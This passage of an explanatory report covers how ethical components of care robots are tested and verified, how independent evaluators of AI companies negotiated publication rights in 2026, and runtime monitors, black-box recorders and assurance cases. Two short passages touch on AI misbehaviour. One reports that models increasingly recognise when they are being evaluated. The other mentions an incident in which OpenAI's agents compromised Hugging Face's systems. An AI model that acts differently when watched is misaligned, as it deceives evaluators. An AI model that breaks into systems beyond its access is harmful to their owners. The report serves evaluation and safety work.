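All three projects used written or drawn dilemmas. Open tests in which outsiders judge the ethical decisions of an actual robot or vehicle seem very rare, with few if any in 2025 and 2026. The Asimov robot's developers, for instance, chose all five of its demonstrations themselves.

Time is one obstacle. The robot that played the human walked at 2 centimetres a second, so crossing 3 metres took two and a half minutes. At that speed, 300 trials would take more than 12 hours of walking and 3,000 would take 125 hours, not counting the time to put the robots back or pick them up when they fall over.

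Testing a whole machine also makes the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluating a system instead of just a model adds sources of variation to the result. If a robot fails to help someone, the ethical component may have chosen badly, or the camera may have missed the person.

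An organiser can avoid much of this by testing the component alone. Outsiders describe a situation, somebody converts the description into the component's inputs, and the component chooses an action within seconds. Whoever converts the description should be independent of the developer and should publish the inputs, because a favourable choice of inputs can hide a failure. A few physical trials can then show whether the robot carries out the component's decisions.

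### Recruiting and paying people

Ethicists are good at noticing inconsistencies, but they aren't the people a care robot will look after. The judges of the claim about falls should include carers and older people, some of whom have fallen. The organiser can invite a random selection of a care service's clients instead of waiting for volunteers, and should report how many declined. The people who approved the rules shouldn't make up the whole panel, because they have a stake in the result.

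Judges should get the same pay whatever they decide, and the pay should be high enough that people who can't afford to volunteer will take part. People who search for faults can get a bounty for each one they find, since nobody will calculate a failure rate from their cases.

It also matters where the money comes from. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture for its work as an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. For a small test of a care robot,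 several developers could pay into a fund that a university or patients' organisation controls. If the developer has to pay alone, it can pay the full amount before the test starts, so that the organiser doesn't lose money if the result is unwelcome.

### What participants and developers may see

Judges shouldn't know whether a person or a machine made a decision. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one written by a person and one by the language model GPT-4, without naming the source. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When the researchers then told them that a computer had written one of each pair, they could usually tell which.

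A fluent explanation can make a bad decision look acceptable. To check for this, judges can rate the decision alone and then rate it again with the explanation. The organiser can then see how many changed their ratings.

Seeing the rules may help people write test cases. Someone who reads that an exception applies when the user is "undressed" will ask about a user in a dressing gown. But people who know the rules tend to write cases about them, and may overlook subjects the rules don't cover. It's therefore worth having some writers who have read the rules and some who haven't.

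Developers shouldn't see the cases until they have handed over a fixed version of the component, or they could adjust it to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of outside access have focused on protecting the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluators' privacy. If the component runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read each case as it arrives. The organiser can prevent this by running the component on its own computer.

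A component that relies on a language model may also behave differently during a test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly learn to recognise when they are being evaluated (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Test cases should therefore look like ordinary use. The article also reports that evaluators often have to share a single connection with strict usage limits, which prevents thorough tests before release. An organiser who needs to run 3,000 cases should get a written guarantee of enough access to do so.

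### Recording disagreement

An average approval rate can hide an important disagreement between groups. Suppose ten carers and ten residents judge a robot's decision to call a resident's daughter against the resident's wishes. If nine carers and three residents approve, the approval rate is 60%, the same as if six of each had approved. But in the first case, most of the residents object, and they are the people whose wishes the robot overrides.

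The organiser should therefore keep every individual answer, with the judge's group and a sentence of reasons. The reasons help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. One judge may object because they think the resident was badly hurt, and another because they think residents should decide for themselves even when badly hurt. A clearer description of the case may satisfy only the first judge.

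Judges also need more options than "right" and "wrong", as the Moral Machine showed. They might find several actions acceptable, reject all the available ones, or need information that the description leaves out. If many judges need more information, the case needs rewriting. If they still disagree about values after that, the report should record the case as disputed rather than as a success for the majority's side, because agreement doesn't make a judgement correct.

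### Who may publish the results

The organiser and the developer should agree before the test, while neither knows the results, who may publish them. AI companies and their outside evaluators argued about publication rights in autumn 2026. Those evaluators examine large AI models and the companies' safety practices rather than ethical components, but they need much the same contract.

Companies had usually had a lot of control over outside evaluations of their models. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of its post. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial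 control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* then reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The evaluators had demanded three minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers: independent control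 of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The terms that followed were more specific. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's October terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, covers OpenAI's November terms by quoting the announcement from Apollo Research, one of four organisations that OpenAI admitted.

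| | Publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Needs Anthropic's approval | Covered by the approval |
| Anthropic, second tier, and third tier (METR) | Needs no approval | Anthropic can require them; evaluators may challenge them publicly without revealing the content |
| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

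Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

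Under these terms, METR's position is clearly stronger than it was in June, at least at Anthropic. But a right to publish doesn't remove all the pressure on an evaluator, which still has a reason to be gentle if it needs the developer's permission for the next test. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings and that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

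The contract for an ethical component can be simpler because there is usually less to hide. The developer might get two weeks to correct factual errors and request redactions in categories that both sides agreed on before the test, such as unfixed ways to deceive the sensors. An opinion article in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold, and that the public version should still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. This seems sensible because it protects the developer's secrets without letting the developer suppress findings.

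Individual testers need protection too. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) reports that independent evaluation of AI has no legal protection, and that many researchers don't report the flaws they find or tell only one of the affected companies. The developer should promise in writing not to sue anyone who follows the test's rules. The organiser should also report flaws to other manufacturers that use the same component or rule set.

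### Repairing and testing again

Someone has to be responsible for resolving each finding. If the component broke one of its rules, the programmers have to correct the code. If it followed its rules and the judges still object, the people responsible for the rules have to change them or explain publicly why they won't. If the inputs described the situation wrongly, the problem lies in the sensors or the software that interprets their data. After any change to the rules or the code, the developer has to rerun the proof.

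Suppose a care robot leaves a fallen user alone because it concludes that the user refused help, and the judges reject this decision. The record shows that the user was unconscious and that the software had treated silence as refusal. Changing the rule about refusals would be a mistake, because the ethical component never received the information it needed.

After a repair, the developer can still rerun the old cases whenever the component changes, to check that nothing has broken. But those cases can no longer support a claim about the failure rate, because the developer has seen them and repaired the component until it passed. If a component fails one of 300 cases and then passes all 300 after a repair, it would still have to pass 300 new cases for the 1% bound to apply.

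Repeated retests also make it more likely that a faulty component will pass by luck. A component that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of handling 300 new cases without a failure. If the developer submits it five times, with new cases each time, and the repairs achieve nothing, it has about a 22% chance of passing at least once. The organiser should therefore publish the result of every round, including the number of cases and what the developer changed between rounds.

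## From the verified component to the working machine

In a working machine, the ethical component relies on sensors and the rest of the software for its description of the situation, and on motors to carry out its choice. A proof about the component doesn't cover faults in those other parts.

### One decision, from camera to motor

The Asimov robot's rescue depends on more than the choice of action. Four cameras locate reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second. The robot's software projects a straight line in the direction the walker is heading and assumes the walker wants to reach the object nearest that line, here the dangerous object A. The controller has proposed two tasks, walking to A and walking to B, but neither would keep the walker away from A.

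The software takes the earliest point on the walker's path that the robot can reach in time, adds two evenly spaced points further along, and simulates an interception at each. The proof covers only the next step, in which the component compares the tasks and stores the best one. The bottom layer of the controller then makes the robot walk. The cycle starts again about a second later. Bremner and colleagues report that the target point shifted during the walk as the robot corrected its predictions.

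Any step before or after the comparison can go wrong. The cameras locate markers, so the robot would not detect a visitor who wasn't wearing any. It would walk to object B while the visitor walked to object A, and all three laws would still hold, because the component would have no basis for rating another task as better for anyone. The software can also wrongly predict where a detected person is going. It assigns an object even to someone heading for a door, so the robot may rush to block a person who is in no danger.

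The robot had plenty of time to respond in the laboratory. The danger zone extended 1 metre from object A, but the robot treated anything within 1.5 metres as too close, to allow for errors. At 2 centimetres a second, the walker took 25 seconds to cross that half-metre margin, long enough for about 25 new decisions. A person walking at 1 metre a second would cross it in half a second, which is shorter than the interval of about one second between decisions.

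The action may fail too. The robot can fall over. The rescue worked only because the second robot's software made it stop, and a person in a hurry may step round a small robot instead.

A change made after the proof is easy to overlook because nothing has visibly failed. If a developer adds a rule that the robot must put down a hot drink before doing anything else, the old proof no longer applies to the robot, even if the rule is sensible.

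### A perfect rule with an imperfect detector

A robot can follow a correct rule and still act wrongly if it makes a detection error. Suppose 1,000 care robots each look after one person, who falls once a year. The rule is to call for help whenever the robot detects a fall, and the component always follows it. The table compares two invented settings of the fall detector. The standard setting raises a false alarm once every 50 days in each home, and the sensitive setting raises one every 10 days.

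| Per year, in 1,000 homes | Standard setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Falls detected | 950 | 980 |
| Falls missed | 50 | 20 |
| False calls for help | 7,300 | 36,500 |
| Share of calls that concern a real fall | 12% | 3% |

The component makes no mistakes with either setting. The more sensitive one misses fewer falls, but the call centre may start to ignore a robot when 97% of its calls are false. Weighing missed falls against false calls is an ethical decision, and engineers make it by setting the detector's sensitivity, which the people who approved the rules are unlikely to check.

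Exceptions require more detectors. Suppose that, to respect people's autonomy, the robot doesn't call if the user refuses help, and its speech recognition wrongly registers a refusal after 2% of the falls the robot detects. With the standard setting, another 19 people get no help (0.02 × 950), which raises the total from 50 to 69.

### Nine rules for a rehabilitation robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes one of the most complete recent attempts to enforce ethical rules on a robot as it runs. Its system, SLEEC@run.time, is for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes follow an exercise and diet programme in a rehabilitation centre. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot their heart rate, activity and glucose trends.

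The robot has nine SLEEC rules, some of which apply only during training or at mealtimes. Under one rule, if a patient is asleep at mealtime, the robot must gently wake them within 5 minutes or else alert a nurse. The enforcement software turns sensor readings into yes-or-no conditions, such as "the room is too warm" at 26 °C or above. It then evaluates the rules and converts any resulting duty into tasks, which the robot's task manager carries out, overriding what it had planned. The enforcement software therefore depends on the rest of the robot to supply its information and carry out its tasks.

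The researchers interviewed four experts about the rules and revised the rules between interviews. The experts, chosen for convenience, were all computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules. They made useful suggestions, one of which led to a new rule about patients who complain of being tired while exercising.

The experts disagreed about the rule on sharing a patient's data. The robot shares training or medical data with anyone who asks, unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorized. The researchers had linked this exception to the patient's autonomy. The first expert said it reflected a legal requirement and did nothing to promote autonomy, while two others thought it protected autonomy. The researchers sided with the first expert.

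This left the robot's behaviour unchanged, but the reason for a rule matters when somebody wants to revise it. Suppose a patient wants the robot to show her results to her daughter, who isn't on the list of authorized people. The rule makes the robot refuse, which looks like a mistake if the exception exists to protect the patient's autonomy, and correct if it exists to satisfy the law. The researchers didn't interview any patients or nurses, who might have had views on this.

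The software was tested on 750 cases, generated by giving random values to the conditions in the rules. In every case, its answer matched the action worked out from the rules. By the 3/n rule, this puts the rate of mismatches below about 0.4% for cases generated in the same way.

The cases came from the rules, and a test program stood in for the robot's perception and actions. The result therefore shows that the software conforms to its rules, but not that the robot would behave well in a ward, where it might fail to notice that a patient is unwell or meet a situation the rules don't cover.

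Under the last exception in the mealtime rule, the robot should alert a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). But in the printed formalization, an exception applies only if every exception before it also holds, and the earlier ones concern patients who are asleep and in REM sleep. An awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia who isn't ready to eat therefore gets only a reminder, and a test generated from the rules would mark the reminder as correct. The researchers defend this kind of ordering for an exercise rule, where it avoids needless interruptions, and say that the robot's other software should handle severe physical problems. But a nurse reading the mealtime rule would probably expect the robot to send an alert for this patient.

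Speed is less of a problem. The mean delay was 76.1 milliseconds, ranging from 63 to 104. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average, and most of the rest was spent passing messages and updating records. The researchers also ran 5,500 cases on 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each basic rule and each exception as a clause. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The robot's nine rules have only 23 clauses. A published rule set for a car has about 58, and artificial sets of roughly that size took about 15 milliseconds.

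These times start when the test program sets a condition. They leave out the time a camera would need to recognise that a patient has stopped exercising, and any wait until the robot can safely interrupt what it is doing.

The researchers also demonstrated one of the rules on a real humanoid robot called ARI. That prototype doesn't yet implement delays or deadlines, so it couldn't wait five minutes and then alert a nurse.

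### Noticing that an assumption has failed

Engineers can't close all these gaps before deployment. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that a component is usually verified before its surroundings are fixed, when nobody can yet confirm its assumptions about them. The paper therefore recommends adding a runtime monitor.

In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) use a single description of the environment for both the proof and the monitor. Before deployment, a model checker verifies the system against every sequence of events the description allows. After deployment, the monitor compares real events with the description, and if they don't fit, the proof no longer covers the situation. Sharing one description prevents developers from updating the proof's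 assumptions but not the monitor's, or the reverse. Ferrando and Dennis tried the method on a car's cruise control and a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

For example, the proof for a care robot might assume that every report of a fall is followed by a report on whether the user is responsive. If the microphone is broken, the second report never comes. The component breaks no rule while it waits, but the monitor can raise an alarm.

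Monitoring can also extend the range of situations in which a machine is safe. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a system that must avoid moving obstacles. With a monitor, the system satisfied its safety property in more situations than its original assumptions covered.

A trained neural network that interprets camera images is harder to verify, because nobody can fully specify what it should recognise. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents an algorithm that calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. A monitor then checks the outputs against that assumption, which might be that a person's reported position never jumps more than half a metre between two images. A monitor that receives only the network's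 outputs would catch such a jump, but it can't detect a person whom the network never reports. Detecting that person requires a second source of information, such as a pressure sensor in the floor.

The monitor may be uncertain as well. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) is about combining the confidence of several monitors. If a proof needs two assumptions that each hold with 90% probability, the probability that both hold is 81% when they are independent and can be anywhere from 80% to 90% when they aren't.

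Runtime verification also requires somebody to decide what to monitor. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) repeats an earlier judgement that specifying this is the biggest obstacle to using the technique successfully. For the Asimov robot, a monitor could check for ties between plans at every decision.

### When stopping is the wrong response

An alarm is useful only if the machine has something sensible to do next. Ferrando (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, suggests that the alarm should trigger separate reasoning about whether the system is still safe. The simplest response is to stop, which suits a factory robot in a cage, but if the Asimov robot stops, the walker may carry on into danger.

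An exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to lift heavy things, can injure its wearer by stopping. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers in a laboratory fitted out as a warehouse. In the scenario, the exoskeleton loses power and freezes while a worker called Paul is lifting a box. The box falls on his face, and he can't raise his arms to protect himself. The paramedic then can't move his injured arm because the device is stiff. The investigators recommended a mechanism to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load. But if it went limp instead, the worker would suddenly have to hold the box alone, so the designers have to weigh the risk of injury from freezing against the risk from going limp.

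Other fallbacks have drawbacks too. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. Flying back takes it past walls and equipment again, and the worst hazard its developers considered was a fire or explosion. A care robot can hand the decision to a person, but at night there may be only one nurse for the whole ward. Camera images sent to a distant call centre would help a stranger judge whether the user has fallen, but they might also show the user undressed.

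The fallback is therefore part of the robot's ethics, and the people who approve the rules should approve it too. It may have to depend on the situation. A robot alone in a room can stop, one supporting somebody's weight should lower them first, and one that has just detected a fall should call a person.

False alarms also matter. A monitor that checks an assumption once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. Even if it gives a false alarm only once in 100,000 checks, it will interrupt the robot nearly once a day on average, and the staff may switch it off.

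### What an ethical black box records

If something still goes wrong, somebody has to find out what happened. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

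One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it. Another describes what the recorder contains. The rest hold the robot's data, which can include its movements, sensor readings, camera images, sound, battery level, wireless connection, the commands it received and its decisions. By default, the recorder might store movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and a camera image every 10 seconds. It stores commands as they occur.

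The draft is a sensible start, but it requires little. Each record of the robot's data must contain the time and a checksum, a short code for detecting damaged data. Nearly everything else is optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. A decision appears as a four-digit number whose meaning the manufacturer chooses, so investigators also need the manufacturer's list of codes. A recorder could conform to the draft and still be useless for examining an ethical component.

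The Asimov robot's recorder is much better for this purpose because it also stores every alternative the robot considered, with its scores, so an investigator can ask whether a rejected task would have been better. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes similar records for robots controlled by neural networks. Existing methods can explain a network's individual predictions, but they can't reconstruct the sequence of decisions that led to an accident. The proposed records would show why the robot chose each action over the alternatives.

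Under the suggested timing, 10 seconds may also pass between images, so the record can miss some accidents, such as a fall that takes less than 2 seconds. The draft's checksum reveals accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. A digital signature would solve this. Recording sound and images in a home also threatens privacy, so people need to agree beforehand on who may read the data and when.

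### How investigators would use the recordings

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, propose that investigators establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. In their fictional example, an elderly woman called Rose climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard and falls. Her care robot is supposed to call for help but doesn't, and a neighbour finds her on the floor some time later.

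The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic, the cleaner and the building manager. Then they read the black box. It shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the home's sensors, and that its own sensors were giving wrong readings, almost certainly because the cleaner had been wiping them with disinfectant. It contains no record of a fall. It also shows that the robot had asked aloud several times for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand these requests.

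The investigators connect these facts using why-because analysis. For each possible cause, they ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. If the connection had worked, the home's sensors could have reported the fall, so the lost connection counts as a cause. Rose had also forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, but it sends its signal through the same hub, so wearing it would have made no difference while the hub was disconnected.

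The investigators conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. They recommend adding a mobile phone connection as a backup and having the robot report connection faults to an engineer instead of to Rose. A verified rule about calling for help after a fall would have changed nothing, because the robot never detected the fall.

The shared hub is a common kind of weakness. If three independent alarms each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If all three also need a hub that is down 2% of the time, they fail together about 2.1% of the time, roughly 20 times as often.

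Recordings don't always settle what happened. In the exoskeleton exercise, the recorder took 12 measurements a second, including the position of each elbow. All of them dropped to zero when Paul fell, which proved the loss of power. Earlier in the story, a colleague had accused Paul of using the exoskeleton to push him over. The recordings showed no arm movement at the time of the alleged push, but a real fault had stopped the recorder from receiving data from the muscle sensors. Winfield and colleagues report that the investigators could not be confident that Paul was innocent. They recommended an alarm to warn the wearer when those sensors fail.

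Such exercises test the recorder and the investigators together. RoboTIPS, the research project behind them, had already staged a care robot accident in July 2022, using five volunteers and a Pepper robot with an ethical black box.

Investigators also need people to speak openly. In aviation, information from major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, and Winfield and colleagues describe similar arrangements inside hospitals and airlines. No comparable system exists for robots in homes, so a cleaner who expects to be blamed may not mention the disinfectant.

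### Checking again after a change

A robot may work for years, and its rules, software and users will change. How much work a change causes depends on what the proof relied on. These are typical cases:

| Change | Does the old proof still apply? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A rule, exception or priority | No | Check the rules for conflicts, rerun the proof and repeat the scenarios with known right answers |
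| A danger threshold in the Asimov robot | Yes, because the proof covers any threshold | Have people review the new value and repeat the physical trials |
| A retrained fall detector | Yes, if it reports the same kinds of information | Measure missed falls and false alarms again |
| More plans to choose from | Only up to the number already checked | Extend the environment model and rerun the proof |
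| A new group of users | Only if the environment model fits them | Ask the new users about the rules and test with them |

SLEEC@run.time can load a new set of rules while the robot is working, but loading rules is much easier than checking them. The researchers' process requires developers to analyze new rules first, which includes checking that the robot never has to open and close a door at the same time. For the Asimov robot with three plans, proving the three laws one after another took 213 hours, or about nine days. A developer who has to correct a dangerous rule can't leave the robot running with it for nine days, so there should be a fallback for that period too.

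A rule set can become unsuitable when new users arrive, even if nobody changes the rules. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues, like Dennis and Fisher, that developers can't settle all of people's ethical preferences before deployment. It distinguishes fixed legal and safety requirements from the choices left open within those limits. For example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but communities may reasonably disagree about how much it may disturb wildlife to get better data. The paper proposes that such systems learn people's preferences while they run and negotiate when those preferences conflict. This is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown how to verify a system that negotiates its ethics.

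A more modest version is possible with existing methods. Developers can offer users a fixed list of settings and prove in advance that the robot meets the legal and safety requirements under every combination, so users can change settings without a new proof. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, which are easy to check for a small component. For many more settings, developers would probably need a general proof instead of checking each combination.

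An update may also arrive while the robot is in the middle of a duty. Suppose the robot has three minutes left to wake a patient or alert a nurse, and the new rules no longer contain that deadline. If it switches to the new rules immediately, it may do neither. Finishing pending duties under the old rules is usually safer, unless the update is meant to remove a dangerous duty. Developers should verify the switch as well as the rules before and after it.

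## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

After the proof, the tests and the work on the whole machine, someone has to decide whether to let the robot near people. The assurance case for that decision divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each, so that a critic can challenge a specific part of the argument.

### A worked case for a care robot

Suppose a developer wants to put a robot in each of 20 rooms in a care home. If a resident falls, the robot should call the staff, unless the resident is responsive and refuses help. The staff also check every room every two hours. The home, the robot and all the figures are fictional.

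The main claim is that the robots are acceptable for calling staff after falls in this home. It rests on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Who outside the developer checked it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a report of a fall, the ethical component orders a call within 2 minutes, unless another report says that the resident is responsive and refuses | Proof: a model checker searched every combination of inputs | Reports reach the component; the installed version is the one in the proof | A university group reran the proof, compared the formulas with the rules and matched the hashes | Whether anything in the home can delay a report |
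| At least 93% of falls lead to a call if the resident doesn't refuse | Tests: 300 staged falls, 300 recorded conversations, 300 calls | Staged falls resemble residents' falls | A testing laboratory chose the cases and judged the results | How well the robot detects a slow slide out of bed |
| The robot should accept a refusal from a responsive resident | Value judgement: 34 of 40 residents of similar homes and 22 of 40 carers agreed | The panel understood the choice | A patients' organisation recruited and questioned the panel | Whether a confused resident's refusal should count |
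| The staff will check on residents as often as before | None yet | The home keeps its current staffing | Nobody | How the staff's habits will change |

No test could establish the claim about refusals. On the panel, 85% of residents agreed with it, but only 55% of carers did. The people responsible for the rules sided with the residents because the refusals the robot would override are the residents' own. The case should name those responsible and record the carers' main objection, that someone in shock may say no and regret it.

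No evidence supports the claim about the staff, but leaving it out would be worse. The British standard BS 8611 defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, argues that it is unethical by definition to leave such harms for people to discover once a system is in use. The developer can't measure the staff's habits before the robots arrive, but can state the risk in advance and get the home to agree to continue its rounds.

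The figure of 93% comes from adding up the ways in which a call can fail. The percentages are 95% upper bounds:

```
robot misses the fall                   6 of 300    at most 3.9%
robot wrongly registers a refusal       1 of 300    at most 1.6%
call doesn't get through                0 of 300    at most 1.0%
component makes the wrong choice        proof       0%
total                                               at most 6.5%
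```

This sum doesn't assume that the failures are independent, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. However, each of the three test results has a 5% chance of giving too low a bound, so confidence in the total is only about 85%. All the remaining risk arises outside the ethical component, so a stronger proof wouldn't reduce it.

Whether 93% is enough depends on what happens after the other 7% of falls. Without the robots, a resident who falls waits an hour on average for the next round. If the staff arrive 5 minutes after a call and keep up their rounds, the average wait with the robots is 0.93 × 5 + 0.07 × 60, or about 9 minutes. If the home then trusts the robots and cuts its rounds to one every eight hours, the average rises to about 21 minutes, still far less than an hour. But the people whose falls don't lead to a call now wait four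 hours on average, which an assurance case that gave only the overall average would not show.

On this evidence, it would be reasonable to approve a three-month trial in this home and nothing more, on these conditions:

- The staff continue their rounds every two hours, and the residents keep their call buttons.
- At least two members of staff are on duty at all times.
- Residents with dementia don't take part until the people responsible for the rules have decided how to treat their refusals.
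- The developer changes no rule or setting without repeating the relevant checks.

The home switches the robots off if the component breaks its verified rule even once, if two falls don't trigger a call, or if the staff miss more than one round in twenty. One violation is enough because the proof rules violations out, so either an assumption is false or the installed software differs from the software in the proof.

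The limit of two failed calls is deliberately strict. If the residents have 40 falls a year in total, the trial will include about ten. Robots that fail 6.5% of the time would have about a 13% chance of failing at least twice. The home might therefore switch off robots that meet the claim, but that would do little harm while the rounds continue.

A trial without failures wouldn't confirm the claim either. Ten falls with no failed call give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 6.5% would take about 45 falls with no failed call, which would mean more than a year in this home. Three months is long enough to learn about false calls and the staff's habits, so the decision to extend the trial should rest mainly on those.

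### What a certifier would need

In this example the developer and the home wrote their own criteria. Certification means that an independent body determines whether a system complies with regulations. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to do this for machines that make their own decisions. They divide a machine's behaviour into three layers, each of which needs different evidence:

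| Layer | In an aircraft | In the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions: fast responses to the surroundings | Autopilot | Steering round the bed |
| Rules: what to do in normal situations | Rules of the air | Calling the staff after a fall |
| Principles: what to do when the rules don't fit or should give way | Airmanship | Entering the bathroom uninvited because someone is choking |

Engineers can test a machine's reactions and analyse them with control theory. Model checking suits its rules. For its principles, Fisher and colleagues recommend verification if the machine reasons about them explicitly, and testing in ethically challenging scenarios if it doesn't. Their framework therefore doesn't require a proof for every machine.

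Formal verification requires much more precision from regulators, because current standards assume a human reader who will interpret them sensibly. To check software, a certifier needs to know which regulations apply, what the system as a whole should achieve, and what it must never do, including things too obvious to mention to a person. The certifier also needs to know how busy the system will be. An air traffic control program could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, so its specification has to include a minimum amount of traffic. The care robot would satisfy the rule about falls if it called the staff every two minutes, so its specification needs a limit on false calls.

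When a machine takes over a person's job, Fisher and colleagues suggest basing its requirements on how people qualify for that job. Pilots have to pass a written exam, but software could store the answers without being able to apply them, so certifiers should test it with scenarios instead. An examiner may also want to check whether a remote pilot understands which rules matter most. For example, if a drone is about to crash, it is better to warn air traffic control and fly into a forbidden but unpopulated area than to obey the boundary and hit a town.

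The most useful part of this procedure covers abilities that nobody tests in people because every competent adult has them. A pilot will notice if a wing comes off, so no regulation requires pilots to check for it. Software needs an explicit way to detect the loss and must then avoid manoeuvres that need both wings. Likewise, a night carer would notice smoke, an icy room or a resident talking nonsense. For each of these, the care robot's developer has to either add a requirement that the robot detect it or state in the assurance case that it won't.

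Fisher and colleagues present this as an outline that needs repeated use and refinement. Home robots also fit poorly into existing regulation in 2020. Depending on the country, authorities treated them as industrial robots, medical devices or ordinary electrical equipment, and in Britain local authorities were responsible.

### What the 2026 report adds

The June 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues came out of a 2024 workshop and draws on 11 case studies, including a triage assistant for emergency departments and a drone for inspecting mines. Its main addition is to explain clearly that nobody has an established way to combine a proof, a simulation and a physical test into one argument, a problem that the care robot's table obscures. Farrell and colleagues also question whether different methods deserve different levels of confidence, and whether they examine the same property.

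In the care robot's case, "fall" does not mean quite the same thing in each kind of evidence. In the proof, it is a message that reaches the component. In the laboratory, it is a volunteer dropping onto a mat, and in the home it may be a frail person sliding slowly out of bed. Adding the figures to get 6.5% assumes that all three are the same event. A certifier should look for such changes of meaning wherever the argument moves from one kind of evidence to another.

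In one case study, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that catches space debris, then checked them by proof, in simulation and on physical hardware. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

The report also supports limited trials. Most autonomous systems described as working in the real world operate under tight restrictions, such as a fenced site or a small range of tasks. Farrell and colleagues regard many of these restrictions as sensible engineering choices that make deployment safe and certifiable. They also want assurance cases to stay open after deployment, so that results from runtime monitors can strengthen or weaken the original claims. The care home could do this by updating the table after every fall.

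They expect standard templates for evidence within ten years, reusable patterns for assurance cases in ten to twenty, and broad acceptance by regulators only after that. AI may speed up the technical work considerably, but it can't do the same for agreement on what evidence regulators should accept.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws on autonomous machines requires a formal proof. These laws differ in who must check the machine and how much the public gets to see.

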